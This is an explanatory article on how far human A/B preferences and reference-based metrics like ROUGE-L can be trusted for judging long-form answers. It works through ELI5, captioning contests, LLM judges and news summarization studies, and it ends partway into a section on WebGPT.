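# How far human A/B preferences can be trusted for long generated answers, and what reference answers do to them

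## What an A/B test of long answers measures, and what "reliable" means

Long-form question answering is the task of writing an answer of a paragraph or more to an open-ended question. Researchers often ask people to judge how well language models do this. In an A/B test, a judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better answer. After a few hundred such choices, the researchers count which system won more often. One of the two answers is frequently a reference answer, which a person wrote and the researchers treat as a standard; some papers call it a gold answer. The vote count is informative only if the judges would vote the same way again and their votes reflect the quality that the researchers care about.

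### A question without an answer key

Much of the research on long answers uses data from a single forum. *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) collected 272,000 questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for explanations that a five-year-old could follow. It kept questions that had at least two more upvotes than downvotes and at least one answer that met the same threshold, and it used the highest-voted answer as the reference. The average answer has 130 words, compared with two in TriviaQA, a dataset of quiz questions.

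One of the ELI5 questions is "How do jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems?" The reference answer first corrects the premise, saying that jellyfish have "a rough nervous system and innate behaviours". It then strays, at least in the extract that Fan and colleagues print, to the animals' lack of a backbone, their short lives and their being over 95% water. A rival answer came from a program that copies sentences from web pages. It starts mid-argument with "But none of these hypotheses make much sense for a jellyfish", though it hasn't mentioned any hypotheses. It then explains that jellyfish have a net of nerves, with a loose ring of neurons around the rim of the bell, that detects light and smells and coordinates the animal's responses.

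Somebody who wanted a relaxed explanation could fairly pick the human answer, and somebody who wanted the mechanism could pick the copied one, despite its broken opening. There is no single correct answer to check either choice against. Fan and colleagues describe each answer as one of several valid ways to address the question, and 63% of their questions have at least one other answer that passed the same vote threshold. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, tested their own system on a portion of ELI5 where questions had about 12 reference answers on average. Those answers may differ partly on purpose, since forum users can read what others have written and add something new.

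### What the judge decides, and what gets counted

Krishna and colleagues ran a fairly typical A/B test. Twenty volunteers, most of them graduate students in computer science, saw a question with two answers in random order, so that any habit of favouring the left-hand answer would cancel out. They chose the answer that addressed the question better and, if they had time, also the more coherent and the more factually correct answer. They could declare a tie and look things up, preferably on Wikipedia.

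Asking about relevance and coherence separately mattered because the winner depended on the question judges were asked. In one test, two versions of the same system differed only in how much randomness went into the choice of each word. When judges were asked which answer was better, the low-randomness version won 65 comparisons, lost 48 and tied 46. On coherence, it won 42, lost 79 and tied 37. Fan and colleagues had asked their judges for a single preference that took both readability and accuracy into account, which left each judge to decide how to weigh the two.

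The win rate is the share of comparisons that a system wins, and its value depends on what happens to the ties. The low-randomness version won 41% of all 159 comparisons on the main question. Leave the ties out and its win rate is 65 out of 113, or 58%. Count each tie as half a win for each side and it is 55%. Researchers use both conventions. The main analysis in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) leaves ties out, while the team behind *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI system that browsed the web to answer ELI5 questions, counted them as half. Counting halves always pulls the figure toward 50%. If *w* is the win rate without ties and *t* is the share of ties, the half-vote win rate is

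0.5 + (1 − *t*)(*w* − 0.5).

Ties are common enough for this to matter. In data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote on paired answers, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* puts the median tie rate at 11.4% across well-sampled pairs of models, and at 21.1% across pairs that were nearly level. Ties pile up where two systems are close. A 55% win rate with hardly any ties is therefore a different finding from a 55% win rate with a third of the votes tied, and a reader needs the tie count to tell them apart. (Tie rules also change how often judges appear to agree.)

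No way of counting recovers how good the answers were. Krishna and colleagues' volunteers reported pairs in which both answers were very good and pairs in which both were very poor, and a vote looks the same in either case. The limit has an exact form in the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired choices. Every answer has a hidden score θ, and a judge prefers answer *i* to answer *j* with probability

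P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

Predicted votes depend only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both changes no prediction, which is why Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, a paper on ranking search results, warn that scores from two different questions are not comparable. A 70% win rate can mean that an excellent system was compared with a good one, or that a poor system was compared with an even worse one.

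Some A/B tests let the judge decline to pick a winner. The instructions for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human preferences, include the option "Neither response is valid" for pairs so bad that there is no point in naming a winner. Among the votes on model answers in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), 17.0% were "both are bad" and another 18.7% were ties, so over a third named no winner. A forced choice would have recorded all of these as preferences. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, distinguishes selecting the best model from characterizing how good it is, and finds that the evaluation techniques of the time concentrated on selection.

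### Consistent judges can be wrong

Reliability is how closely repeated judgments agree, whether they come from different judges or from the same judge at different times. Validity is how well the judgments measure the quality the researchers want to measure.

The less familiar check of reliability is to ask the same judge again later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of chatbot responses, then compared the same pairs again after three days. Across 75 comparisons, they preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much" better and 58.6% when they had called it only "slightly" better. With such a small sample, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Still, judges who match their own earlier choices about two times in three can hardly match each other much more often.

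Even high reliability would not show that judges prefer the correct answer. Suppose one answer to the jellyfish question is fluent but accepts its false premise, explaining that jellyfish have no nerves and simply drift, while the other is clumsy but describes the nerve net. Ten judges who know no biology might all pick the fluent answer, and all pick it again a month later. Their judgments would be perfectly reliable, but the test would have failed to identify the correct answer.

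Something similar has happened with real judges. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) reanalysed ratings of 1,600 news article summaries by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers (people paid per task through an online platform, usually without training in the subject) had rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. A single crowdworker's ratings correlated respectably with the average of the other four (0.61 to 0.63), but the experts' average barely correlated with the crowd's average (0.006 to 0.072).

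The crowd's ratings varied with the article but hardly with the system that wrote the summary. The system explained about 1% of the variance in the crowd's ratings, no more than would be expected by chance, compared with 18 to 34% for the experts. Ranking the 16 systems by the crowd's ratings would therefore have meant ranking noise, and a reliability check would not have revealed the problem. On Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, the crowdworkers scored 0.49 and the experts only 0.41 in their first round. The experts reached 0.71 in a second round, after seeing each other's scores.

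This evidence is limited because the panels rated summaries rather than choosing between long answers, they worked under different procedures, and the data don't prove that the experts were right. But both panels received the same instructions and each was internally consistent, so at most one of them can have been measuring the qualities the instructions named. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, adds that biased or oversimplified guidelines can produce high agreement on their own, and that agreement is sometimes low because careful readers differ on the question.

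### Correcting agreement for luck

Raw agreement, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict, always overstates their reliability a little, because judges who guess will also match some of the time. Fan and colleagues report that at least two of three crowdworkers agreed almost 100% of the time on whether an answer's fluency was good, neutral or bad, but random guessing would produce such a match about 78% of the time. The more informative figure is that all three workers agreed around 60% of the time for most systems, compared with the 11% expected from guessing.

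Cohen's kappa takes out the part that guessing would give:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the raw agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement that two judges would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall habit of picking A or B. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Take two judges who vote on 100 pairs and agree on 70 of them:

| | Choices split evenly | Both judges pick A 80% of the time |
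|---|---|---|
| Both pick A | 35 | 65 |
| Both pick B | 35 | 5 |
| They differ | 30 | 30 |
| Raw agreement | 70% | 70% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% |
| Kappa | 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.02 / 0.32 ≈ 0.06 |

When both judges favour A overall, each picks B in 20 of the 100 pairs, but they both pick B in only five. If each judge had chosen those 20 pairs at random, they would both have picked B in four pairs on average.

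Kappa depends on what "A" stands for. In the skewed example, "A" has to be a system that wins most of the time, wherever its answer appears on the screen. If "A" is instead the left-hand position and the order is random, each judge picks "left" about half the time, however lopsided the contest. Chance agreement drops back to 50%, and the same votes give a kappa of about 0.40. Both figures are correct. With systems as labels, kappa measures whether the judges agree about which pairs the usual loser wins, while with positions as labels it measures whether they agree more often than two people tossing coins would. Readers need to know which labels a paper used in order to interpret its kappa.

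Skew can go much further than 80%. In *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), two annotators checked 400 short scenarios written for a benchmark of chatbots that remember their users' preferences. These were yes-or-no checks rather than A/B choices, but the arithmetic is the same. When checking whether the user's request was natural and answerable, one annotator accepted 397 scenarios and the other 394, and they never rejected the same one. They therefore agreed on 391 of the 400, or 97.75%. Chance agreement was 97.77%, so kappa was −0.010. They also checked whether the remembered preference should apply, where yes and no were both common. There they agreed 99.25% of the time, and kappa was 0.985. On a third check, they agreed that the preference was still valid in all 400 scenarios, which leaves kappa undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

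Nearly all the requests were fine, and both annotators marked them so, so −0.010 is not a sign of careless work. But it does mean there is no evidence that these two could pick out the bad requests, and if the check was meant to find them, 97.75% is not reassuring. James describes another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement is more stable when the data are skewed. On the same counts it comes to about 0.98. Two respectable coefficients differ this much on the same judgments, which is a good reason to print the raw counts as well.

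Krippendorff's alpha is more convenient than kappa when there are more than two judges or when some judges skipped some items. It also corrects for chance, but is calculated from disagreement, as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. On a graded scale, it can count a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one. With two judges and two options, it is very close to kappa (0.403 for the evenly split votes above).

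All these coefficients describe item-level results, the verdicts on single pairs of answers. Most readers want a system-level result, the verdict on a system averaged over many pairs. The two can differ. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares crowdworkers with experts on the same pairs and reports large disagreement on individual items, which a ranking of only a few systems hides.

### Three uses of a reference answer

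Researchers use reference answers in these studies as competing answers, as standards to measure against, and as aids to the judge, and each use has different requirements.

An opponent is one of the two texts that the judge compares. Fan and colleagues, for example, had judges compare the top-voted forum answer with each of their systems' outputs. A human answer used this way only has to be a fair sample of what a person would write.

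When a reference answer is used as a yardstick, the human judge never sees it. Instead, a program scores each new answer by its resemblance to the reference. ROUGE-L, which is widely used on ELI5, bases its score on the words that the two texts share in the same order. Gehrmann and colleagues found that almost all common metrics for generated text depend on references, and that the comparison gets less reliable as the task gets more open-ended. One reference, or even a dozen, has to represent every good answer. The copied jellyfish answer could lose points for describing a ring of neurons where the reference describes water content. Krishna and colleagues built a system that outscored human answers on ROUGE-L, but their judges strongly preferred the human answers.

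When a reference answer serves as an aid, the judge sees it next to the two anonymous answers. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an audit of this kind. The annotators all had at least a bachelor's degree in a scientific or technical field. They had instructions to put correctness first and to consider length, fluency and formatting only when the answers were otherwise equal. A reference used as an aid has to be correct, because a judge who does not know the subject will probably believe it.

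ELI5 references were chosen for their popularity. Fan and colleagues checked 500 of them and found that 94.5% fully addressed the question. That is a good rate, but it would still leave about 15,000 weak references in the whole collection. For example, one person asked what it is when everything looks really bright for a moment and then goes back to normal, and the reference answer is "Time to see a doctor." Almost any system could beat that answer in an A/B test, yet a proper explanation would get a low score from a metric that measures similarity to the reference.

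## Why a system can outscore human answers on a metric and lose to them

In 2021, Krishna and colleagues built the highest-scoring system on ELI5 and then showed that the score meant very little. A search component picked seven Wikipedia passages that looked relevant to the question, and a language model read them and wrote an answer. The team had trained the language model first on about 28,000 books published before 1919, to encourage long and coherent writing, and then on ELI5 itself.

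KILT is a public leaderboard that ranks systems on ELI5 and other tasks that require outside knowledge. The system scored 23.2 ROUGE-L there, while the best earlier entry scored 20.6. The scale runs from 0 to 100, so it is hard to tell whether 23.2 is good. To find out, the team scored a range of other texts on the 1,507 validation questions, for which they had the human answers. Some of these texts didn't answer the question at all.

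| Text scored on the validation questions | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Best-scoring answer to any of seven similar training questions | 28.5 |
| Best-matching human answer | 26.2 |
| The new system | 24.4 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 |
| The question, copied out five times | 20.0 |
| BART + DPR, an earlier system | 18.5 |
| An answer to a random training question | 16.2 |
| RAG, an earlier system | 16.1 |

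The new system outscored the longest human answer by 3.2 points on the metric. The question repeated five times scored within 1.2 points of the same human answer, and higher than two systems that looked up documents before writing.

The team suspected that the metric was misleading, so they asked volunteers to choose between the system's answers and the same longest human answers. The volunteers preferred the human answer 138 times and the system's answer 29 times, with 36 ties (68% to 14%). When the system chose its words more randomly, the human answers won 203 to 49, with 31 ties (72% to 17%). The gap was wider on factual correctness, where the human answers beat the less random version 65 to 2, with 19 ties.

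These judges were the twenty volunteers described earlier, mostly computer science students, and many of the topics were unfamiliar to them. The crowdworkers in the same paper had a different job, checking whether validation questions had close copies in the training data.

In interviews, the volunteers said that both answers were often fluent and similar in style, but that one eventually drifted off topic. For example, the high-randomness version's answer to "Why are almost all boats white?" starts with cost and ease of cleaning, then claims that many boats have "an airbreathing function" that helps them stay afloat, "which is a good thing if you're a pirate". The system had learned the style of ELI5 answers, and near the end it adds "Edit: I forgot to mention", as if a forum user had amended the post.

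### Answers from irrelevant documents

The team also ran a control that exposed a second problem. They kept the trained system the same but replaced the seven retrieved passages with random Wikipedia paragraphs when it wrote its answers. ROUGE-L fell only from 24.4 to 24.2, which suggests that the system made little use of its sources. The volunteers showed only a small preference for the answers written with relevant documents, choosing them 78 times and those written with random documents 64 times, with 51 ties (40% to 33%). For the high-randomness version, they preferred the answers written with random documents 63 to 52, with 54 ties (37% to 31%).

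The volunteers separated human answers from machine answers by a wide margin, so they were not simply guessing. More likely, the two sets of answers were about equally good because the system was ignoring its documents. Word overlap supports this explanation. About 52% of the words in the normal answers also appeared in the retrieved passages, compared with 51% for answers from a system that had never seen those passages.

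Krishna and colleagues topped a leaderboard for answering questions from retrieved documents with a system that did not use the documents. The leaderboard's combined score could not reveal this because it measured whether the system had found the right document and whether the answer resembled a reference, but not whether the answer was related to the document. The system could score well without the documents partly because it had been trained on paraphrases of most of the questions. Crowdworkers compared 300 validation questions with similar ones from the training set and found at least one paraphrase for 81% of them.

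### How ROUGE-L turns two texts into a number

ROUGE-L dates from 2004, when Chin-Yew Lin proposed it for scoring summaries. It starts from the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order. The words don't have to be next to each other. Let *L* be the number of words in this list, *m* the length of the answer and *n* the length of the reference. Precision is *L*/*m*, the share of the answer that matches, and recall is *L*/*n*, the share of the reference that matches. In the usual form, which gives the two equal weight,

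ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*L* / (*m* + *n*).

Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

Suppose the reference is the nine-word sentence "the sky is blue because air scatters blue light". A wrong ten-word answer, "the sky is blue because the sea reflects blue light", shares the seven-word subsequence "the sky is blue because … blue light" with it, so it scores 14/19, or 74 out of 100. A correct answer, "air molecules deflect short wavelengths more than long ones", shares only "air" with the reference and scores 2/18, or 11.

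Long answers never score near 74. For two answers of 150 words each, a score of 16.2, the level of a random training answer, corresponds to a common subsequence of about 24 words. Any two English paragraphs of that length will share about that many words in the same order, since "the", "is", "of" and "because" turn up everywhere. The longest human answer's 21.2 corresponds to about 32 words and the system's 24.4 to about 37, so the system beats the human answer by about five words in 150.

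Krishna and colleagues give an example in which the metric fails badly. A human answer to a question about shielding electronics, which explains that the metal container must conduct and have no gaps, scored 18.6. An answer to an unrelated question, about "fast lanes" and "slow lanes", scored 19.4. An answer that the system wrote from random documents scored 24.8, though it mostly repeats that the protection is expensive.

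### Where the extra points came from

Length matters a lot for short answers. The system scored 24.4 with its full answers of 187 tokens (roughly, words). When the team cut the answers to their first 93 tokens, the score fell to 23.4, and at 18 tokens it was 17.4. The formula accounts for some of this. The common subsequence can't be longer than the answer, so an answer of *m* words can't score more than 2*m*/(*m* + *n*) against a reference of *n* words. An 18-word answer to a question with a 130-word reference can therefore score at most 24, even if every word matches.

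Longer answers scored better mainly because they contained more distinct words. Repeating the 18-token answers ten times, to bring them back to full length, raised their score only from 17.4 to 18.2.

Length probably helped the system against other systems. Answers from a public demonstration of an earlier model averaged 59 words, and cutting the new system's answers to about that length lowered their score by 2.2 points. It is less clear that length helped against people, because the human answer used for comparison was the longest available. Its length may even have lowered its score. A 400-word answer can score at most 49 against a 130-word reference, because unmatched words reduce precision.

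**Words from the question** are likely to appear in reference answers too. Nearly everyone who explains why boats are white will write "boats" and "white", which is why copying out the question could score 20.0. In the system's answers, 13.4% of the nouns and numbers also appeared in the question, compared with 8.3% in the human answers. In the high-randomness version the share was 9.1%, and ROUGE-L was also lower, at 22.6. This is consistent with question words raising the score, but two versions of one system can't establish a cause.

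**Best-match scoring** also gave the system a small edge. KILT compares an answer with every reference for the question and keeps the highest score. The system's answer had about 12 references to match, while the human answer had about 11 because it was itself a reference and couldn't be compared with itself. It was also the longest reference, and perhaps the most thorough. The system could score well by resembling it, but the human answer could only be scored against the others.

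Forum habits may have lowered the human scores further. If Reddit users avoid repeating one another, two excellent comments on the same question can score poorly against each other. This habit would not have kept obvious points out of the system's answers.

To get around this, Krishna and colleagues suggested looking at answers to similar questions in other threads, whose writers were not responding to the same comments. The best of those answers scored 28.5, compared with 26.2 for the best match within a thread. That difference is unreliable because the search covered the answers to seven questions, and a bigger pool gives a higher maximum. When the team used only the most similar question, the best answer scored 22.4. It is still unknown how many points people lose by avoiding repetition.

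The 26.2 also changes what "beat humans" means for this system. The team obtained that score by comparing the human answers to each question with one another and keeping the highest-scoring pair. The system scored 24.4, which is lower than that human answer but higher than the longest one. Neither human answer is typical, since one was chosen for its length and the other for its score on the metric. A general claim about beating humans would need the average score of all the human answers.

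### Why some text can nearly always beat the average person

The causes above are particular to ELI5 and ROUGE-L. There is also a general reason, and it applies to any measure of similarity.

Write *s*(*x*, *y*) for the similarity of a text *x* to a reference *y*. Let *Y* be an answer drawn at random from all the answers that people would write to the question. The expected similarity of *x* to a human answer is then

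*f*(*x*) = E[*s*(*x*, *Y*)].

Now draw another human answer, *X*, independently of *Y*. Its expected score is E[*f*(*X*)], which is just the average of *f* over human answers. An average can't exceed a maximum, so

max *f*(*x*) ≥ E[*f*(*X*)],

where the maximum runs over every possible text, whoever or whatever wrote it. The two sides are equal only if practically every human answer reaches the maximum, meaning that all of them are equally typical and nothing could be more typical. If people's answers vary in how typical they are, some text resembles human answers better than the average human answer does. The argument uses nothing about *f* except that it gives each text a fixed score, so it works equally well for best-match scoring against a dozen random references.

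Suppose three people explain what causes traffic. One names rush hour and crashes, another names road works and rain, and the third names badly timed lights and merging lanes. We score each answer by the causes it shares with a reference, using the ROUGE-L formula but counting causes instead of words. Any two of these answers score 0 against each other because they have no causes in common.

A system now answers "rush hour, road works and badly timed lights". Its answer shares one cause with each person's answer, so it scores 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4 against every reference. It would outscore the human answers even if each were also compared with itself, because each would then score 1 against itself and 0 against the other two, averaging 0.33.

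This calculation doesn't measure whose answer is better. The score would be 0.4 whether a judge preferred the system's answer because it covers more ground or the person's because it explains how one car merging badly can make forty others brake.

The inequality shows only that a reversal is possible. RAG and BART + DPR both scored below the longest human answer, so the existence of a high-scoring text doesn't mean a system will produce one. Something has to steer the system toward high scores, and development normally does. Krishna and colleagues tried settings for the randomness of word choice from 0.0 to 1.0, in steps of 0.1, and kept the one that performed best on the validation set. This was the low-randomness setting, whose answers the volunteers found clearly less coherent than those of the high-randomness version.

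### The premise that fails

The step from "higher score" to "better answer" feels natural, and it rests on an argument that people rarely write out:

1. The system's answers resemble the reference answers more closely than the longest human answers do.
2. The reference answers are good.
3. If one answer resembles good answers more closely than another does, it is the better of the two.
4. So the system's answers are better than the longest human answers.

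The ROUGE-L scores support premise 1, at least if resemblance means shared words. Premise 2 has exceptions on ELI5 but is mostly sound, and the volunteers clearly thought well of the human answers. The conclusion is false according to the same volunteers, and the error is in premise 3.

People keep believing premise 3 because it is true at the extremes. A word-for-word copy of a good answer scores 100, and a useless string of random letters scores 0. But everything in the ELI5 table, from an off-topic forum post to a human answer hand-picked for its score, scores between 16 and 29. Within that range, the ordering has little to do with quality, since the copied question ranks above two working systems.

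Even if a metric completely misplaces human answers, it could still correctly rank systems of the same general kind by the quality of their answers. The ELI5 experiment supports this only weakly, since the version of the system with the higher ROUGE-L won on relevance but lost on coherence. An older contest provides better evidence, though it also produced a reversal.

### Image captions, 2015

The same thing happened to systems that describe photographs six years before the ELI5 experiment. In the 2015 MS COCO captioning challenge, the organisers compared one-sentence captions from teams' programs with human captions, both by metric and by human judgment. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2016) describes Google's entry, which tied for first place with one from Microsoft.

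The BLEU-4 metric counts runs of one to four words that a caption shares with the references. CIDEr also measures shared phrases but gives more weight to rare, informative ones. METEOR also gives credit for synonyms. The metric scores below come from development images, while the human judgments come from the contest itself.

| | Google's system | Human captions |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 32.1 | 21.7 |
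| CIDEr | 99.8 | 85.4 |
| METEOR | 25.7 | 25.2 |
| Judged as good as a human caption, or better | 27.3% | 63.8% |
| Passed as human-written | 31.7% | 67.5% |
| Correctness, 1 to 5 | 4.11 | 4.84 |
| Detail, 1 to 5 | 2.74 | 3.43 |

The system outscored the human captions on every metric but did worse than them on every human judgment. The 63.8% is a useful benchmark because it comes from comparing human captions with other human captions. A system as good as people would have scored about 64% on that question, rather than 50% or 100%.

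On the contest's test images, human captions came 13th of 16 entries by BLEU-4, 11th by ROUGE, 6th by CIDEr and 3rd by METEOR. Despite these differences, the metrics agreed closely overall. The correlation with CIDEr was 0.87 for BLEU-4, 0.91 for ROUGE and 0.98 for METEOR. A researcher who checked one metric against another would have been reassured, and wouldn't have learned that all four ranked some machines above people.

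The contest does support the weaker premise, though. Google's entry came first in both automatic and human evaluation, and Vinyals and colleagues found that a better metric score generally meant a better captioning system. *Learning to Evaluate Image Captioning* (2018), a later attempt to build a metric that tracks human judgment, tests metrics by their correlation with the contest's human judgments across 12 of the teams. That is a sensible test of whether a metric can rank captioning systems, but it can't show whether the metric would rank a human correctly, because human captions differ from machine captions in ways that machine captions may not differ from one another.

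Even where human captions scored highest on a metric, the metric could understate their lead. On Flickr8k, a smaller collection of photographs, Vinyals and colleagues report scores on BLEU-1, which counts single words, of 48 for an older system, 63 for their own and 70 for human captions. The human score includes a correction for the missing-reference handicap, which adds back the average gain a human caption would have got from one more reference. Human raters, who scored captions from 1 to 4, gave the older system 2.08, the new one 2.37 and the human captions 3.89. The new system had closed about two thirds of the gap between the older system and people on BLEU-1, but only about a sixth of it in the human ratings.

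The system often reused generic captions that loosely fit many photographs, but this wasn't what earned its score. In an early version, 80% of the top captions appeared word for word in the training data. When the team later changed the system to consider fewer candidate captions, that share fell to 60%, and BLEU-4 rose by more than two points.

The contest's organisers anticipated this risk. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), which introduced the contest's data and scoring server, notes that people may judge two very different captions equally good. It calls human evaluation essential for telling whether new algorithms are improving or merely overfitting to a metric. Paragraph-length answers are harder to evaluate than captions because a photograph limits what a sensible caption can mention, whereas a question like "What causes traffic?" has very many good answers.

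### Language models as the metric

Researchers now often replace word-overlap metrics with an LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares answers. The inequality above holds for any fixed scoring rule, including an LLM judge's ratings, so some text will get at least as high a rating as the average human answer, even though a capable judge would not give a high mark to a question copied out five times. How much this matters in practice depends on whether models tend to write such text and whether it deserves the rating.

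A strong model that prefers its own answers may be right. We can only call the preference a bias if independent evidence shows that the other work was better. Human work is sometimes still better. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

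In an earlier round of the same project, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 to design a graphic and gave it many examples of the group's style to follow. The model produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while a human designer produced a clean and simple one. A judge that valued completeness above all could easily prefer the cluttered chart. The leading models met 65% of the items on the group's checklists, but Hong and colleagues say that the group would have rejected or revised the work on every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it.

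The evidence on how strongly LLM judges favour their own kind of writing is mixed. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own output and were sometimes more biased. But Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly. Models wrote all the stories, so this result doesn't show whether LLM judges undervalue human writing.

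*Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, compares what language models write when aiming for popularity with what real readers voted for. The researchers collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. Votes depend heavily on how many people see a question, so the researchers ranked each answer only against others to the same question and sorted the answers into four levels of engagement. For 900 of the questions, they also asked language models to write an answer aimed at each level.

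The models' answers contained more claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation when the target engagement level was higher. Readers' votes didn't follow that pattern. On subjective questions, explicit reasoning had a correlation of 0.64 with engagement level in answers by the model DeepSeek, but −0.08 in real answers. Striking or memorable expression predicted real votes better, with a correlation of 0.22. Zhang and colleagues then trained a simple program to predict engagement from such features. When trained on machine answers, it ranked other machine answers almost perfectly (0.95) but real answers no better than chance (−0.07). It still ranked machine answers well (0.76) when trained on real ones.

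Four LLM judges also ranked real answers to the same question. Their average correlation with the real ranking ranged from −0.13 for ChatGPT to 0.18 for Claude. They picked the most popular of the four answers between 8% and 16% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. This below-chance rate probably makes the judges look worse than they are. Two of them had a median correlation of 0.258, which is consistent with giving three of the four answers the same score, and a judge that can't separate the answers will often fail to name a winner.

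The study shows that a model's predictions of what readers will like can be very consistent on machine text and nearly useless on human text. ROUGE-L had a similar weakness on ELI5, where it was least trustworthy for comparing machine answers with human ones. The votes don't prove that the LLM judges were wrong about quality, because votes also reflect timing, the author's reputation and the site's ranking algorithm, and a witty one-liner can collect more of them than a careful explanation. The study also didn't ask the LLM judges to choose between human and machine answers.

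Zhang and colleagues did ask people to compare human and machine answers directly. A hundred university students saw 134 pairs, each with a real answer from one of the sites and a model's answer to the same question. By majority vote, they judged the machine answer more human-like in only 6.7% of pairs. But when asked which answer they would rather like or endorse, they chose the machine's in 60.4%. The human answers were ordinary posts matched by engagement level, not the longest answer in the thread, so the comparison was easier for the machine than the one in 2021. Even so, we can no longer assume that people will prefer the human answer.

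## When human reference answers win the comparison and when they lose

Krishna and colleagues' volunteers preferred the human answer in 68% of comparisons and the system's in 14%, which gives the system a win rate of 23% if ties count as half. Later the same year, WebGPT had a win rate of 69% against human answers from the same forum. The WebGPT team presented the two figures together as a sign of progress. Much of the rise surely was, but the teams also chose different human answers for the comparison. Krishna and colleagues used the longest answer to each question, while the WebGPT team used the one with the most votes, which can be a single line.

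"Preferred to the human answer" therefore means little unless we know who wrote that answer, what reward they received for it, and how the researchers selected it.

### One model, two sets of human summaries

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) show how much the choice of human answer matters in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*. They used two standard collections that pair each news article with a reference summary. The references came from text published with the articles and were not written as summaries for the test. CNN/Daily Mail uses the bullet-point highlights that the websites publish with a story. XSUM uses the bold opening of a BBC story, which the dataset's builders deleted from the article.

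One Daily Mail story is about a ruby-studded Hermes handbag on sale for £140,000. The reference starts with a "rare tote" and ends "Kim Kardashian and Victoria Beckham are both fans of Hermes", but never gives the price or says that Hermes made the bag. It works well enough as highlights under a headline and a photograph, but is confusing on its own.

For 100 articles from each collection, three crowdworkers judged whether each summary was faithful to the article and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. Most of the systems outscored the references. On XSUM, raters judged the reference faithful only 37% of the time, compared with 97% for Instruct Davinci, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. XSUM's references are the opening sentences of BBC articles, which the dataset's builders removed from the text. Most were presumably accurate, but raters probably couldn't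 verify names and numbers that appeared only there.

The team then commissioned new references. They hired six writers on the freelance platform Upwork, all with experience of blog posts or marketing copy, after a trial on five articles. The writers covered 50 articles from each collection, in about 50 words each, as if for a newsletter. They earned $4 a summary. The team estimated that one took 12 to 15 minutes, so this comes to $16 to $20 an hour. Crowdworkers rated a sample of 100 of the new summaries on the same scales:

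| | Faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset references | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |

The model's summaries score 0.67 points higher on coherence than the dataset references and 0.13 points lower than the freelancers' summaries. A researcher who had only the dataset references would have concluded that the model wrote far better summaries than people do.

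Six judges then compared the model's summaries with the freelancers' in a blind A/B test. Each read the same 100 pairs and could call a tie. Overall, they preferred the two sides equally often, but they barely agreed on which summary in a pair was better (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07). Some judges leaned towards the model and others towards the writers, so the even split is partly the result of opposing tastes cancelling out, and a different six judges might have produced a winner. They agreed more on which summary contained more facts (alpha was 0.32), and that result was also nearly even. One judge had also written summaries for the project and had paraphrased heavily in them, yet preferred the model's largely copied summaries 57% of the time. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues find that gap intriguing, but 57% over 100 pairs could easily be chance.

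The XSUM references were also a poor standard for scoring other summaries. Across systems, the rank correlation between ROUGE-L and human ratings of faithfulness was −0.27, so systems whose summaries most resembled the references tended to be less faithful. When the team computed ROUGE-L against the freelancers' summaries instead, the correlation became clearly positive. Showing Instruct Davinci five of the references as examples lowered its faithfulness on XSUM from 97% to 77%.

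*Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) solves the quality problem by having language models write the references, since a model can produce hundreds in a few hours. These references may well be better for ranking systems. But a score against them measures how closely a system's output resembles another model's, so it no longer shows how the system compares with people.

### WebGPT's two human opponents

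*WebGPT* compared its model's answers with the top-voted Reddit answers and with answers by the human demonstrators whose recorded work the model was trained on. The demonstrators were contractors, usually with a degree, who were paid by the hour and took about 15 minutes per answer, using the same text-based browser as the model. Judges preferred the model's answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time.

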